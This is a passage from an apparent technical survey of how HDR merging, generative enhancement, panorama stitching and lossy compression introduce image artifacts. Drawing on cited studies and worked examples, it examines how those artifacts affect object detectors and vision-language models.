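Several recent methods change the capture as well as the merge. *AdaptiveAE* (2025) trains a system to choose the settings of three exposures, since longer ones reduce noise but increase blur and ghosting. Kim and colleagues take all the exposures at once with several cameras and use a depth sensor to match pixels that show the same point. Ji and colleagues place two rolling-shutter cameras behind a beam splitter. Each camera starts exposing all its rows together but reads them one after another, so the last row read collects the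 most light. The cameras read in opposite directions, which gives most rows one long and one short exposure. The middle rows get nearly equal exposures, so the method relies on a neural network to "hallucinate" some of the missing contrast there.

Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that the time between frames affects the quality of the merged image. They tested five merging methods on frames that simulated one camera taking exposures in sequence, and again on frames that three cameras took simultaneously. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is based on the average squared difference from a reference image and is higher for a closer match. Simultaneous capture improved four of the five methods. One of these rose from 31.3 to 33.6 dB, and their own method rose from 30.7 to 39.4 dB. The fifth method fell from 28.9 to 27.1 dB. The comparison does not isolate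 the effect of ghosting, because cameras mounted side by side see slightly different views and the method that gained most was designed for that arrangement.

Recent software also leaves some ghosting. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,738 exposure sequences, and in their examples recent methods left ghosts and distortions around a lamp pole. Their own method scored 28.72 dB on scenes with controlled motion, compared with 28.64 dB for the best competitor.

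Such scores are a poor measure of ghosting. An image has a PSNR of 28 dB if every pixel is off by 4 percent of full brightness, or if 1 percent of the pixels are off by 40 percent and the rest are exact. The 40 percent error matches the pedestrian example if the wall is at full brightness. Most people would not notice the slight change in brightness in the first case, but the ghost in the second could make a detector report a second person.

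The reference images are another limitation. No perfect merged picture of a moving scene exists, so researchers have to construct a reference. Liu and colleagues mainly used scenes that stayed still during each bracket, merged them with several programs, had raters pick the best result, and asked photographers to retouch it. This gives a clean picture that people like, but its brightness may not be right at each point.

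Ghosts can also enter training data through merged photographs. Maquignaz (2026) estimates in *Full Dynamic Range Sky-Modelling For Image Based Lighting* that an average outdoor scene spans 22 stops, or about four million to one, so photographing the sky and the sun together takes widely different exposures. The Laval sky database, for example, consists of sky images that researchers merged from several exposures, and clouds can drift between exposures. If the merge smears the edge of a cloud, a model trained on the image to generate skies will learn the smear as part of a real sky.

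### Effects on object detection

Onzon, Mannan and Heide treated the motion artifacts of HDR sensors as an open problem and tried to avoid merging exposures. They trained a network to choose a single exposure that would help a detector find cars, people and other road users. On a test vehicle with two cameras side by side, the detector reached a mean average precision of 32.4 out of 100 with this network and 28.8 with a standard exposure control that aims for medium brightness. Both cameras took single exposures, so the test shows that the choice of exposure affects detection, but it doesn't measure how much ghosting reduces accuracy.

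A successor did compare single exposures with merged ones. Onzon, Bömer and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*, gave three exposures to a detector separately and let it combine them internally, after extracting features from each. They compared this feature fusion with a conventional merge of raw frames ("Raw HDR") and with a neural merge developed for moving scenes ("Deep HDR"). One of their tests used 418 scenes at the entrances and exits of tunnels:

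| Input to the detector | Cars and vans | People | Traffic signs | Mean of six classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure, chosen by a network | 74.2 | 40.7 | 39.8 | 35.9 |
| Raw HDR | 79.2 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 37.5 |
| Deep HDR | 79.1 | 39.8 | 37.0 | 36.2 |
| Feature fusion | 80.2 | 45.6 | 42.0 | 39.3 |

Merging helped with cars, but neither merge beat the single exposure on traffic signs. On the larger main test set, feature fusion was 2.7 points better than Raw HDR and 2.3 points better than Deep HDR.

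The experiment can't show that ghosting caused these gaps. The team simulated all three exposures from frames that an HDR sensor had already recorded, so nothing moved between them, and any ghost in the original frame would have been in every method's input. In the supplement to the 2024 paper, Onzon and colleagues offer a different explanation, that compressing a wide dynamic range into one image reduces contrast somewhere, possibly in the part that contains the traffic sign.

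Kim and colleagues ran YOLOv8 on 90 labeled frames. It found 83 percent of the objects with their own merge, compared with 81 and 78 percent with two other methods, but 90 frames are too few to put much weight on a difference of two or three points in recall. The difference in false detections was larger. Their reported recall and F1 scores imply that about 65 percent of the detections were correct with their merge, compared with 57 and 53 percent with the other methods. Ghosts could produce these false detections, but so could the halos around headlights. In the paper's example, strong headlight glare had destroyed the shape of a car.

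Making an image look better doesn't always help a good detector. *HDR Imaging for Dynamic Scenes with Events* (2024) tested methods that turn a blurry photograph into a sharp HDR image using data from a sensor that records changes in brightness. On 796 images of moving scenes, most of the methods improved the results of YOLOv5s, a small detector. None of the existing methods improved those of the much larger YOLOv8x, although the paper's new method raised its score by 28 percent. This is possibly because the larger detector could already handle much of the blur, so it had less to gain from a repair that added artifacts of its own.

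Capturing the whole range in one exposure also avoids ghosts. Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025), in *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, studied modulo sensors, whose pixels restart from zero when they are full. With 1,024 levels, a brightness of 2,500 wraps around twice and appears as 452, and software has to work out the number of wraps from the surrounding pixels. YOLOv10 detected objects about as well in the reconstructed images as in conventional HDR images, and much better than in saturated ones, which is good evidence that saturation harms detection. But miscounting the wraps would create a new artifact, in which a bright area suddenly turns dark.

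Researchers have rarely isolated the effect of ghosting on detection. The experiments above also change the range, contrast, blur or whole reconstruction method. Rendered video, like the street scenes that Hu and colleagues used for rolling shutter, would allow a cleaner test. The same software could merge exposures from a single instant and then exposures a few milliseconds apart, using the same weights and the reference frame's labels both times. Any drop in the score would then come from motion between exposures.

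### Detail the sensor did not record

An ordinary HDR merge can put light in the wrong place, but all of that light came from the scene. Some newer deghosting methods can also add content that the camera never recorded. *UltraFusion* (2025) treats merging as guided inpainting, in which a generative model fills in missing parts of one exposure using another as a guide. It can handle exposures up to 9 stops apart, a 512-fold difference in exposure. When the exposures differ more or the scene moves more, the guide constrains the result less, and more of the picture comes from what the model learned in training.

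In March 2023, a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested whether Samsung's Galaxy S23 Ultra really captured the detail in its moon photographs. According to PhoneArena, the user shrank a picture of the moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it, displayed it on a screen in a dark room and photographed it from the other end of the room. PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023) reports that the blur was meant to remove any detail from the picture. The phone still produced a moon with detail that no lens could have captured from the screen.

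Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* describes failed attempts to reproduce the result. Its writer and more than half a dozen colleagues used the same blurred image, and at best their moon was slightly less blurry than the original. This does not necessarily contradict the first test. Samsung (2024) explains that the enhancement runs only after the camera's Scene Optimiser function has recognized the moon, and a different screen, distance or room could have prevented that recognition. The failed attempts do show that the effect is less reliable than the original post suggested.

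Galaxus, an online retailer's magazine, reports that the same user ran a second test, pasting a plain gray square onto the moon and photographing the screen again. The square was still there, but it now had the texture of the moon's surface. If the phone had pasted in a stored photograph of the moon, the square should have disappeared. Ordinary sharpening should have left the square plain, because it contained no detail to sharpen. The result fits a network that has learned the texture of the moon's surface and adds some of it to whatever it identifies as the moon.

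Samsung's descriptions are less specific. Digital Camera World's *Are Samsung phones faking the images they capture of the moon?* quotes a 2021 statement that "no image overlaying or texture effects are applied", and that the software reduces blur and noise. Samsung's 2024 explanation says the phone combines several frames and uses "deep learning-based AI" to enhance details. The gray-square test agrees with the 2021 denial of overlays but is hard to reconcile with the denial of texture effects, unless the processing changed between the phones of 2021 and the S23 Ultra.

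The moon is an unusually safe subject for AI-enhanced detail because it always shows nearly the same face to Earth, so the detail a network has learned will usually be right. A classifier that only has to name the object will get the right answer even when the detail is wrong. But someone looking for a new crater could miss it, because the network could cover it with familiar texture.

Generative zoom, which Google introduced on the Pixel 10 Pro in 2025, applies the idea to subjects that vary much more. It has to invent much of the detail because high zoom uses so few of the sensor's pixels. For example, a phone with a 12-megapixel sensor behind a 5x lens uses one twentieth of the sensor's width and height at 100x zoom, or 30,000 pixels. To deliver a 12-megapixel picture, the software has to produce 400 pixels for every one recorded.

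Several readings of a distant license plate may fit the recorded pixels, whereas the moon has one familiar appearance. Suppose a smudge is an R in 55 percent of cases and an A in 45 percent. A text-recognition model that receives the smudge can report low confidence. If the zoom always draws the more likely letter, the model receives a sharp R and reports it with high confidence, but it is still wrong 45 percent of the time. The enhancement has hidden the uncertainty without adding any information about the plate. Masud and colleagues found one altered license plate, so such errors do happen, but a single example can't establish how often.

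Enhancement could still improve a model's average score by making poor images look more like its training images. That may be enough for a photo library that sorts pictures into dogs and cats. Onzon, Mannan and Heide reject this approach for self-driving cars, arguing that detection and navigation systems have to measure the real world.

In a fair test, researchers would photograph printed text and faces from far away, with the enhancement on and off, and check a model's answers against close-up photographs of the same subjects. They should count confident errors separately from failures to answer, because a sharper picture can reduce the failures while increasing the errors.

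## Panorama stitching

Sweeping a phone across a scene for a panorama can take several seconds, long enough for someone to cross the street, while the frames of an HDR merge are usually a fraction of a second apart. Stitching software usually takes each pixel from a single photograph instead of averaging several, so a person who moves can appear as two solid people, as half a person, or not at all.

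### Registration, seam finding and blending

*Object-centered image stitching* (Herrmann, Wang and colleagues, 2018) divides stitching into three steps. Registration aligns two photographs by finding points that appear in both, such as the corner of a window, and warping one photograph until the points coincide. Seam finding determines which photograph supplies each pixel of the panorama. Blending smooths any transition still visible.

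Most programs treat seam finding as a search for the lowest total cost, which they call the energy. In simplified form,

E = λ × (number of invalid pixels) + sum of V(p, q) along the seam

A pixel is invalid if the panorama takes it from a photograph that doesn't cover that spot, and λ sets the price of doing so. The second part adds up the cost of each pair of neighboring pixels, p and q, that come from different photographs. A typical cost is

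V(p, q) = |A(p) − B(p)| + |A(q) − B(q)|

where A and B are the aligned photographs. If they have the same colors at both pixels, the switch costs nothing and nobody can see it. With two photographs, software can find the exact minimum efficiently. With three or more the problem is NP-hard, but approximate methods work well in practice.

The stitching algorithm considers only color and picks the seam with the smallest total difference between the two photographs, so the seam can run straight through a person. Suppose someone in a gray coat (level 100) stands in front of a gray wall (level 105) in photograph A and has left by the time of photograph B. Counting the pixels on both sides of the seam, a cut through the coat has a difference of 5 + 5 = 10 per row, or 2,000 over 200 rows. There are bushes on both sides of the person, and the wind has moved their leaves, so the photographs differ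 there by 20 levels. A seam around the person therefore has a difference of 40 per row, or 8,000 in total. The algorithm cuts through the coat, and the panorama shows half a person next to a wall.

A seam can have zero energy and still duplicate a moving object. If a pedestrian walks in the direction of the sweep, they may be on the left of the overlap in A and on the right in B. A seam between the two positions crosses only unchanged background, so its energy is zero, but the panorama contains both copies. A seam to the left or right of both positions also has zero energy and would show the pedestrian once, but minimizing the energy does not favor it. If the pedestrian walks against the sweep, the same middle seam removes them from the picture.

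Blending can't repair a seam that cuts through a person. Herrmann and colleagues use Poisson blending, which keeps the differences between neighboring pixels within each photograph but shifts the overall brightness and color until the step at the seam disappears. This works well when one photograph is slightly brighter than the other, but when the seam has cut through a person, it may hide the sharp edge that would have revealed the cut. In one well-known failure, Google Photos cropped a man's body and blended him into the mountains behind him.

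### Parallax and motion

Some stitching errors occur even when nothing in the scene moves. If the lens changes position between photographs, near objects shift more than distant ones, an effect called parallax. If a phone moves 10 centimeters sideways between two photographs and its camera records about 60 pixels per degree, a signpost 2 meters away shifts by about 170 pixels and a house 20 meters away by about 17. A single warp that aligns the house leaves the signpost about 150 pixels out of place, enough for it to appear twice.

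Better registration can reduce parallax errors by warping different parts of the picture differently. A companion paper from the same group, *Robust image stitching with multiple registrations* (2020), includes a street scene in which Photoshop duplicated a stop sign, while the paper's own method showed it once. Because the sign was stationary, parallax is the likely cause. But as with rolling-shutter correction, alignment can't restore hidden background, and the paper's results also have pieces missing. In one scene, the method deleted part of a car's hood and front wheel, yet the paper rated the result the best of those compared because the car body had no visible artifacts. That standard may suit attractive photographs, but it is a poor one for images used by a model that has to measure the car.

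Herrmann and colleagues argue that only a better seam, not better registration, can conceal motion within the scene. If a pedestrian moves between shots, aligning the buildings perfectly still leaves two pedestrians, and the software has to select one.

### Penalties for damaged objects

To make that choice, Herrmann and colleagues run an object detector on the source photographs before looking for a seam. The software matches two detections if they belong to the same category and share enough matching points. It then adds three penalties to the energy:

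- The cropping penalty grows with the length of any cut through an object. It is zero if the whole object comes from one photograph or if the object is missing from the panorama.
- The duplication penalty applies when the panorama includes a point on an object from one photograph and the same point from the other.
- The occlusion penalty lets the software mark an area as unknown when the only way to fill it would be to show an object a second time. In one example, a person's legs hid a piece of sidewalk, and the software colored that area magenta instead of showing the legs.

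The stitcher can still make the errors these penalties discourage. In the gray coat example, going around the person adds 6,000 more to the seam's total than cutting through, so the cropping penalty has to exceed 30 per row before the seam moves. None of the penalties discourages leaving an object out entirely. Herrmann and colleagues note that a panorama can often omit unimportant objects without looking worse, but a system that counts pedestrians would get the wrong number if one were left out.

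The paper also uses detectors to evaluate finished panoramas. It counts the distinct objects in the source photographs, treating matched detections as one object, and compares this count with the number detected in the panorama. A higher number in the panorama suggests that something was duplicated, and a lower number suggests that something was left out. In a scene with two people, the detector found both in the new method's panorama, only one in those made by Photoshop and a research method called APAP, and none in a third program's. In another scene, two competing methods duplicated a bicycle. The paper compared each bicycle with the original using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The bicycle in its own panorama scored 0.90, while the copies from the other methods scored between 0.15 and 0.40.

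Herrmann and colleagues report these results for individual pictures and give no overall success rate. They chose difficult pictures because no standard collection of stitching problems existed. The evaluation also favors their method, because they use a detector both to guide the seam and to evaluate the result. If the detector misses an object, the method does not protect it during stitching, and its loss may not count as an error.

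The paper suggests a simpler test for duplication that needs no matching and only checks whether the panorama contains more objects than all the source photographs together. This test misses the most common case, in which one person appears once in each of two photographs and twice in the panorama, because both totals are two.

Matching objects across photos can also fail, especially when they look alike. If the software treats two different traffic cones as the same one, the duplication penalty favors removing a real cone. On a crowded street, every possible seam may cut through someone.

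Later methods still have to deal with moving people. *Pano360* (2026) estimates the camera positions for all photographs together, which avoids the errors that build up when software aligns them in pairs. It also combines several criteria to place the seams. Its comparison on a busy outdoor scene still includes a result with ghosting and a seam through a person.

### The wedding-dress photograph

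In 2023 the comedian and actor Tessa Coates posted an iPhone photograph of herself trying on a wedding dress in front of two mirrors. PetaPixel's *‘One in a Million’ iPhone Photo Shows Three Versions* describes Coates and her two reflections in three different poses. Coates had one arm up and one down, her left reflection had both arms down, and her right reflection had both arms up at the waist. Coates wrote that the picture was neither edited nor a panorama.

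A technician at an Apple store told Coates that the phone had taken a burst of images from left to right and made "an AI decision" to stitch them together. AppleInsider's *A bride-to-be discovers a reality-bending mistake in Apple's computational photography* similarly reported that the software did not recognize the mirrors, treated the three figures as different people and selected the best moment for each. AppleInsider later added that the photographer had used panorama mode.

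Ordinary burst merging is too fast to explain the picture. According to TechRadar's *Mystery solved*, the phone combines nine images almost instantly, and the exposure time here was about 1/100 second. Nine such exposures in a row take about a tenth of a second, which is hardly enough time to move both arms to a new position.

The YouTuber Faruk Korkmaz found better evidence in the picture's dimensions. PetaPixel's *Mystery of ‘One in a Million’ iPhone Photo Solved* reports that it measured 3,028 by 3,948 pixels, whereas an iPhone 12 normally produces 3,024 by 4,032. Korkmaz concluded that the photographer had switched to panorama mode, perhaps by accident, and easily recreated the effect in a bathroom mirror. In that mode the phone records different parts of the scene at different times, so Coates could change position during the sweep.

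The file carried no panorama label because the sweep was too short. TechRadar's own tests confirmed that if the photographer stops early, the phone still stitches a small panorama but doesn't label it as one. Gruber (2023) points out that Apple's Photos app also labels ordinary photographs as panoramas if someone crops them wide enough. Anyone who used the label to remove stitched images from a dataset would therefore keep the Coates photograph and discard some ordinary ones.

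Gruber also noted that Coates did not take the picture, which explains how Coates could sincerely deny that it was a panorama. He thought Korkmaz was probably right about the mechanism but still suspected a publicity stunt. Even if it was a stunt, the phone would have produced the picture in the same way.

The seam formula explains why the picture looks so clean. The seams probably ran across walls or mirror frames, which didn't change during the sweep, so frames taken at different moments matched almost exactly where they were joined. People noticed the error only because a reflection has to match the person in front of it. Without the mirrors, the left side of the photograph could be a few seconds older than the right and nobody would have reason to suspect it.

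### Street View

A rig with several cameras doesn't need to sweep across the scene, but it can still produce bad seams. *Seamless Google Street View Panoramas* (Krainin and Liu, 2017) describes a car-mounted rig of 15 cameras and three causes of error. The first is miscalibration. If a camera points in a slightly different direction than the software assumes, the software misplaces its image. The second is timing differences between cameras. If two neighboring cameras fire 10 milliseconds apart, a car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour moves 14 centimeters between the two exposures, and an oncoming car at the same speed shifts by 28 centimeters relative to it. The third is parallax, which occurs because the 15 lenses can't occupy the same point.

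Google already recalibrated the cameras frequently and used a rough model of the scene's shape to correct for parallax, but visible seams remained. Krainin and Liu added software that computes optical flow in each overlap, which estimates where each pixel in one image appears in the other. The software discards matches in areas with too little texture, such as plain sky, then warps all the images at once so that the remaining matched points line up.

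The second step is difficult because the overlaps cover only a small part of each image. Many warps would align the edges, and some would badly distort the middle. Krainin and Liu therefore require the warp to vary smoothly across the image. An older approach also closed the gaps, but it made the Sydney Opera House look wobbly.

The published examples include repaired pictures of Tower Bridge in London, the Christ the Redeemer statue in Rio de Janeiro and an SUV in traffic. A smooth warp can probably hide a vehicle's shift of a few centimeters between exposures, although the repaired picture won't exactly match any one moment. The warp would not help with a pedestrian who walked several meters during a phone sweep. Krainin and Liu show pictures before and after the repair but don't report how many seams it fixed or whether it improved any model's accuracy.

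### One tree in two panoramas

A system that counts objects in Street View can count the same tree twice even if every panorama is free of artifacts. The car takes panoramas at short intervals, so neighboring ones show many of the same trees, and the error arises only when the system adds the detections together. Li and Yao (2020), in *3D Map System for Tree Monitoring in Hong Kong*, give the example of two trees that each appear in two panoramas and become four points on the map.

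Li and Yao reduced such duplicates by ignoring part of each panorama and merging points within about 4 meters of each other. The best size for the ignored part differed between the two roads they checked on site, so no single setting could give the right count on both. Merging would also combine two real trees standing closer together than that.

For *Simultaneous multi-view instance detection with learned geometric soft-constraints*, Nassar, Lefèvre and Wegner (2019) labeled 6,020 trees in Pasadena, each in the four panoramas nearest to it, which produced about 25,000 boxes. A program that treated every box as a separate tree would overestimate the total about fourfold. They also list stitching artifacts among the things that make it harder to recognize the same tree in different panoramas, so a bad seam can contribute to double counting.

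Map coordinates are less useful for finding duplicates within a single panorama. A pedestrian who appears at both ends of a street gets two locations far apart, and a program that merges nearby points would keep both.

### Ghost animals in aerial mosaics

Wildlife surveys provide some of the clearest measurements of how models handle stitched images. A drone takes overlapping photographs while flying back and forth, and software combines them into one large map-like picture called a mosaic. Animals that move between photographs can leave ghosts in the mosaic, as in HDR merging.

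In *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of large mammals*, Lenzi, Barnas and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on four mosaics of a caribou herd in Manitoba. They labeled ghosts separately from adults and calves, and compared the detector with an observer who had taken part in the fieldwork.

| Mosaic (flight height) | Ghosts among the animals the observer marked | Adults found by the detector | Ghosts found by the detector |
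|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (120 m) | 4 of 95 | 100% | 86% |
| 2 (120 m) | 25 of 109 | 91% | 57% |
| 3 (75 m) | 10 of 63 | 98% | 100% |
| 4 (75 m) | 34 of 136 | 100% | 54% |

The detector found nearly all the adults in every mosaic but missed almost half the ghosts in the two mosaics that had the most ghosts. It also mistook some ghosts for real animals. In the second mosaic, nine of the 13 detections it wrongly labeled as adults were ghosts.

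Ghosts made up 73 of the 403 animals the observer marked, or 18 percent. If every ghost duplicated an animal that also appeared intact, including them would raise the count by 22 percent, from 330 to 403. But if some were the only trace of an animal, leaving them out would make the count too low, and a blurred shape alone doesn't show whether a ghost is a duplicate.

The exact percentages are uncertain. In the fourth mosaic, the detector's hits and misses add up to 57 ghosts, although the observer marked only 34. The team cut the mosaics into overlapping tiles and may have counted some animals more than once. Other observers also disagreed about what counted as a ghost, and the average count for that mosaic was about 55. Lenzi and colleagues did not run the detector on the original photographs, so the study measures how well it handles ghosts but not how much stitching reduces accuracy overall.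 The herd was mostly resting, and faster animals would probably leave more ghosts.

*On the move* simulated different flight patterns over moving animals and found that back-and-forth flights overestimated the animals' numbers more as the overlap between photographs increased, even after allowing for mosaicking. Flights with no overlap gave good estimates, but software needs overlap to build a mosaic.

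Uncorrected counts from drone images can be far off. DroneXL (2025) reports that in a survey of giant river turtles on the Guaporé River in the Amazon, people reviewing the drone images counted nearly 79,000 turtles, while observers on the ground estimated about 16,000. The researchers had marked 1,187 turtles with white paint and tracked their movements, which they used to correct the drone count to about 41,000. The University of Florida's *Study reveals world’s largest turtle nesting site thanks to smarter drone surveys* (2025) gives the same corrected figure.

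Stitching explains only part of the gap. In *Counting aggregated animals in orthomosaics?*, Ismael Brack (2025) explains that the correction covers double counts, turtles that arrived or left during the survey, and turtles that were not visible during a flight. Brack also warns that building a mosaic while animals are moving can itself cause counting errors.

How the software builds the mosaic may also matter. *First New Zealand fur seal population assessment at the Bounty Islands* used software that reconstructs the shape of the ground from features that stay in the same place across many photographs. According to the paper, this should produce fewer ghosts than simple stitching, because moving animals are less consistent from one photograph to the next. The paper did not compare the two methods to test this. The same process could also make a moving pup disappear from the mosaic.

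### Microscope slides and the edges of 360-degree images

Many microscopes photograph a slide in small tiles and stitch them together, which can leave visible seams. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* warns that a model that outlines cells may detect a false edge at a tile boundary, or fail to recognize a cell that the stitching has split or misaligned. The paper offers this as advice to developers and doesn't measure how often these errors occur.

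If the tiles are 2,000 pixels wide and a cell is 40 pixels across, about 2 percent of cells lie across a vertical boundary and another 2 percent across a horizontal one. Nearly 4 percent of cells touch a seam, but most of these would look normal if the tiles lined up well. Shifting a tile by one or two pixels would hardly change the cell count, while shifting it by 40 could remove a cell or show it twice.

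Outsiders often can't check the alignment directly because commercial scanners usually delete the original tiles after stitching them, as *Stitching and registering highly multiplexed whole-slide images of tissues and tumors* explains. The paper's solution was to scan the same specimen twice on each machine and look for places where the two results disagreed. This can reveal inconsistent stitching, but it would miss any error that a scanner repeated in both scans.

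Split objects can also cause trouble when the stitching has no errors. A full 360-degree panorama must be cut somewhere to fit on a flat image, so an object at the cut appears partly at the left edge and partly at the right. *Panoramic Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a test on 76 such objects in which SAM2, a widely used model for outlining objects, performed significantly worse. Unlike a bad stitching seam, this cut loses no image content, so software can rotate the panorama to rejoin the two parts. The survey found no shared benchmark that measures whether models handle these edges consistently.

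### Animals with extra legs

Stitching can give a walking dog a fifth leg by joining parts of two photographs. No test in the literature above asks vision-language models (VLMs) about such pictures, but *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked five VLMs to count the legs in images of animals edited to have one extra, giving birds three and mammals five. On average, the models answered correctly only 2.12 percent of the time. The paper concludes that they relied mostly on what they had learned about animals instead of inspecting the picture.

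Those models date from the first half of 2025, so current ones may do much better. The edited images were also not stitched. A real stitching error might leave a cut edge, a ghost or a repeated patch of grass, any of which could make the error easier for a model to detect.

The paper also scores answers against the picture rather than the scene, so it would mark "four" as wrong even when a stitching error added the dog's fifth leg. If it scored against the scene, a model that always assumes four legs would seem robust to this artifact, but that model would also miss the injury in an accurate photograph of a three-legged dog.

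## Lossy compression and resizing

Nearly every photograph goes through lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. JPEG damage is usually easy to recognize, but some other compression methods add false detail that hides the damage.

### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one value for brightness and two for color. People see fine detail in brightness better than in color, so software often keeps only one pair of color values for every 2 by 2 block of pixels. This step, called chroma subsampling, reduces the number of values in each block from 12 to six.

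The software then divides the brightness values and each set of color values into 8-by-8 blocks. A cosine transform converts the 64 values in a block into 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one pattern. The first coefficient represents the block's average, and the others represent progressively finer stripes and checks.

Most of the loss comes from quantization, which divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. To display the picture, the decoder multiplies that number by the step again. With a step of 16, two coefficients of 23 and 7 change as follows:

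23 / 16 = 1.44, which rounds to 1, and 1 × 16 = 16

7 / 16 = 0.44, which rounds to 0, and 0 × 16 = 0

A brightness coefficient of 7 represents a faint pattern that changes any pixel by less than 2 levels out of 256, so few people would notice its removal. The last stage packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss, and long runs of zeros take up very little space.

The quality setting, from 1 to 100, scales a standard table of steps. At quality 90 the largest step is 24, according to *DocQT* (2026), a paper on detecting forged documents. The step of 16 in the example belongs to quality 50, and other settings treat the same coefficients differently:

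| Quality | Step | 23 becomes | 7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 | 24 | 6 |
| 50 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

### Blocks, ripples and stray color

Block patterns appear because the software rounds each block separately. At quality 10, it rounds the first coefficient to a multiple of 80, so a block's average brightness can only change in jumps of 10 levels. A sky that brightens smoothly from level 98 to level 118 turns into flat squares at 98, 108 and 118.

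Ringing appears around sharp edges. Encoding the edge of a black letter on white paper requires many fine patterns that cancel out everywhere except at the edge. When quantization removes some of them, the rest no longer cancel, and faint ripples spread from the letter to the border of its block.

Color bleeding comes mainly from chroma subsampling. If a group of four pixels contains two from a red brake light and two from a gray bumper, all four get the same half-red color. Each pixel keeps its own brightness, so the light keeps its outline while its color spreads onto the bumper.

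### Repeated saving and video

Saving a JPEG again at the same quality does little further harm if the blocks stay in the same place, because every coefficient is already close to a multiple of its quantization step. Saving it at a different quality can add new errors. For example, a coefficient of 23 becomes 16 when saved with a step of 16, then 12 when saved again with a step of 12. Saving once with a step of 12 would have produced 24, much closer to the original.

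Cropping can also cause damage by shifting the block grid. The old block edges then lie inside the new blocks, and the encoder uses bits to preserve them as if they were part of the scene. *Artifact Filtering versus Artifact-Compensated Training in JPEG to JPEG AI Recompression* (2026) describes the same problem in converting old JPEGs to JPEG AI, a new standard based on neural networks.

Video coding adds errors that persist across frames. The encoder describes most frames by copying blocks from other frames and adding a quantized correction. If the correction rounds to zero, the copied content doesn't change, so a patch of road may keep a faint trace of a car that has passed. The trace can last until a later correction or a frame encoded in full replaces it. Several frames that show the same faint object may therefore all have copied it from a single frame.

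### Model accuracy at different quality levels

Mild compression has little effect on what models recognize, but it can affect finer judgments. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine VLMs on the same images at JPEG qualities of 70, 80 and 90 and at a default setting. The ranking of the models changed only once on MME, a general benchmark, but it changed much more on a task of deciding which of two marked points was closer to the camera.

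The large changes in ranking may reflect only small changes in accuracy. Feng and colleagues' scores for the depth task are consistent with a test of only 85 questions, on which the models tied for second place got 66 right and those tied for fourth got 65. Two more correct answers would move a model from fourth place to second. The paper gives ranks rather than accuracies for the compression test, so it doesn't show how many answers changed.

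Chroma subsampling can matter more than quantization when the information is in fine color patterns. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) tested this with images optimized to steer a model's answers. One small VLM lost 34.0 points of accuracy when the images were saved at quality 95, and 33.9 points when they were chroma-subsampled and then saved losslessly. At quality 75 without subsampling, it lost only 2.1 points. Ordinary photographs don't depend on such delicate patterns, so the effect on them should be much smaller.

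Small color errors also matter when a model measures colors exactly. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) gave a VLM a tool for sampling colors in optical illusions. Compression sometimes gave two identically colored areas slightly different values, and the model concluded that the colors really differed. It also mistook gray fringes left by compression for boundary lines.

Severe compression harms ordinary recognition too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tested nine open VLMs on more than a million images from 11 codecs (compression methods). They used JPEG quality settings of 1, 3, 5 and 6, far lower than people normally use for photographs. At quality 1, common software sets every quantization step to its maximum of 255, which leaves only nine possible values for a block's average brightness.

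The results below are for Qwen-Chat-7B, an older model. In the object test, the model must say whether a particular object is in the picture. The caption score measures agreement with human-written descriptions, and the text test is scored out of 1,000. ELIC is a neural codec designed to keep pixel errors small.

| Compression | Object test | Captions | Reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 6 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 311 |
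| JPEG, quality 5 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 280 |
| JPEG, quality 3 | 77.1 | 60.4 | 202 |
| JPEG, quality 1 | 75.7 | 56.4 | 173 |
| ELIC, largest files tested | 84.8 | 95.7 | 467 |

As JPEG quality dropped from 6 to 1, the text score fell by 44 percent and the object score by only 8 percent. A chair can remain recognizable as a few colored blocks, but a letter depends on strokes that may be one or two pixels wide. The object test's yes-or-no questions are also easier to guess. ELIC did better than the quality 6 JPEGs on all three tests, with files that were slightly smaller on the first two and less than half the size on the third.

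Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared versions of InternVL3 with 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters and found that larger models didn't consistently lose less accuracy. Their JPEG settings stop at 6 and those of Feng and colleagues start at 70, so the two studies don't show where in between accuracy starts to fall.

### Resizing and decoding

Compression often occurs together with low resolution, which can do more damage. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) imitated a set of real scans by converting documents into grayscale JPEGs at 72 dots per inch and adding a diagonal stamp. The question-answering score fell from 0.825 to 0.244 when the text recognition program Tesseract read the documents, while a vision-language model scored 0.756 on the same degraded pages. A line of ten-point type is only ten pixels high at that resolution, so JPEG compression was probably not the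 main problem. The imitations were easier than the real scans, on which the same model answered only 17.6 percent of the questions correctly.

The order of compression and resizing also matters. If software shrinks a 12-megapixel JPEG photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, each 8-pixel compression block becomes less than one pixel wide, and most of the block pattern disappears. If the software shrinks the photograph before compressing it at the same quality, the classifier receives the full block pattern. We therefore can't judge from the quality setting alone how much damage reaches a model.

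Resizing can also change an image without leaving visible damage. Suppose a black wire, one pixel wide, runs down a wall at brightness level 200, and software shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width. A method that keeps every fourth pixel either leaves the wire fully black or removes it. One that averages each group of four pixels produces a gray line at level 150. Interpolation that uses only the two nearest pixels can leave the wire black, remove it, or turn it gray, depending on where it falls. A model trained on images resized one way therefore receives different pixel values when images are resized another way.

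Decoders differ in similar ways, as *SysNoise* found for common software libraries. They can differ in how they restore the color values that subsampling removed. If two neighboring stored values are 100 and 180, a simple decoder repeats them as 100, 100, 180, 180, while a smoother one produces 100, 120, 160, 180. Their outputs match over most of the picture but differ along colored edges, by 20 levels in this example.

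Such differences can also distort comparisons between models. Feng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the choice of resizing filter changes the scores of image generators, and they recommend that benchmarks fix the compression quality and input resolution.

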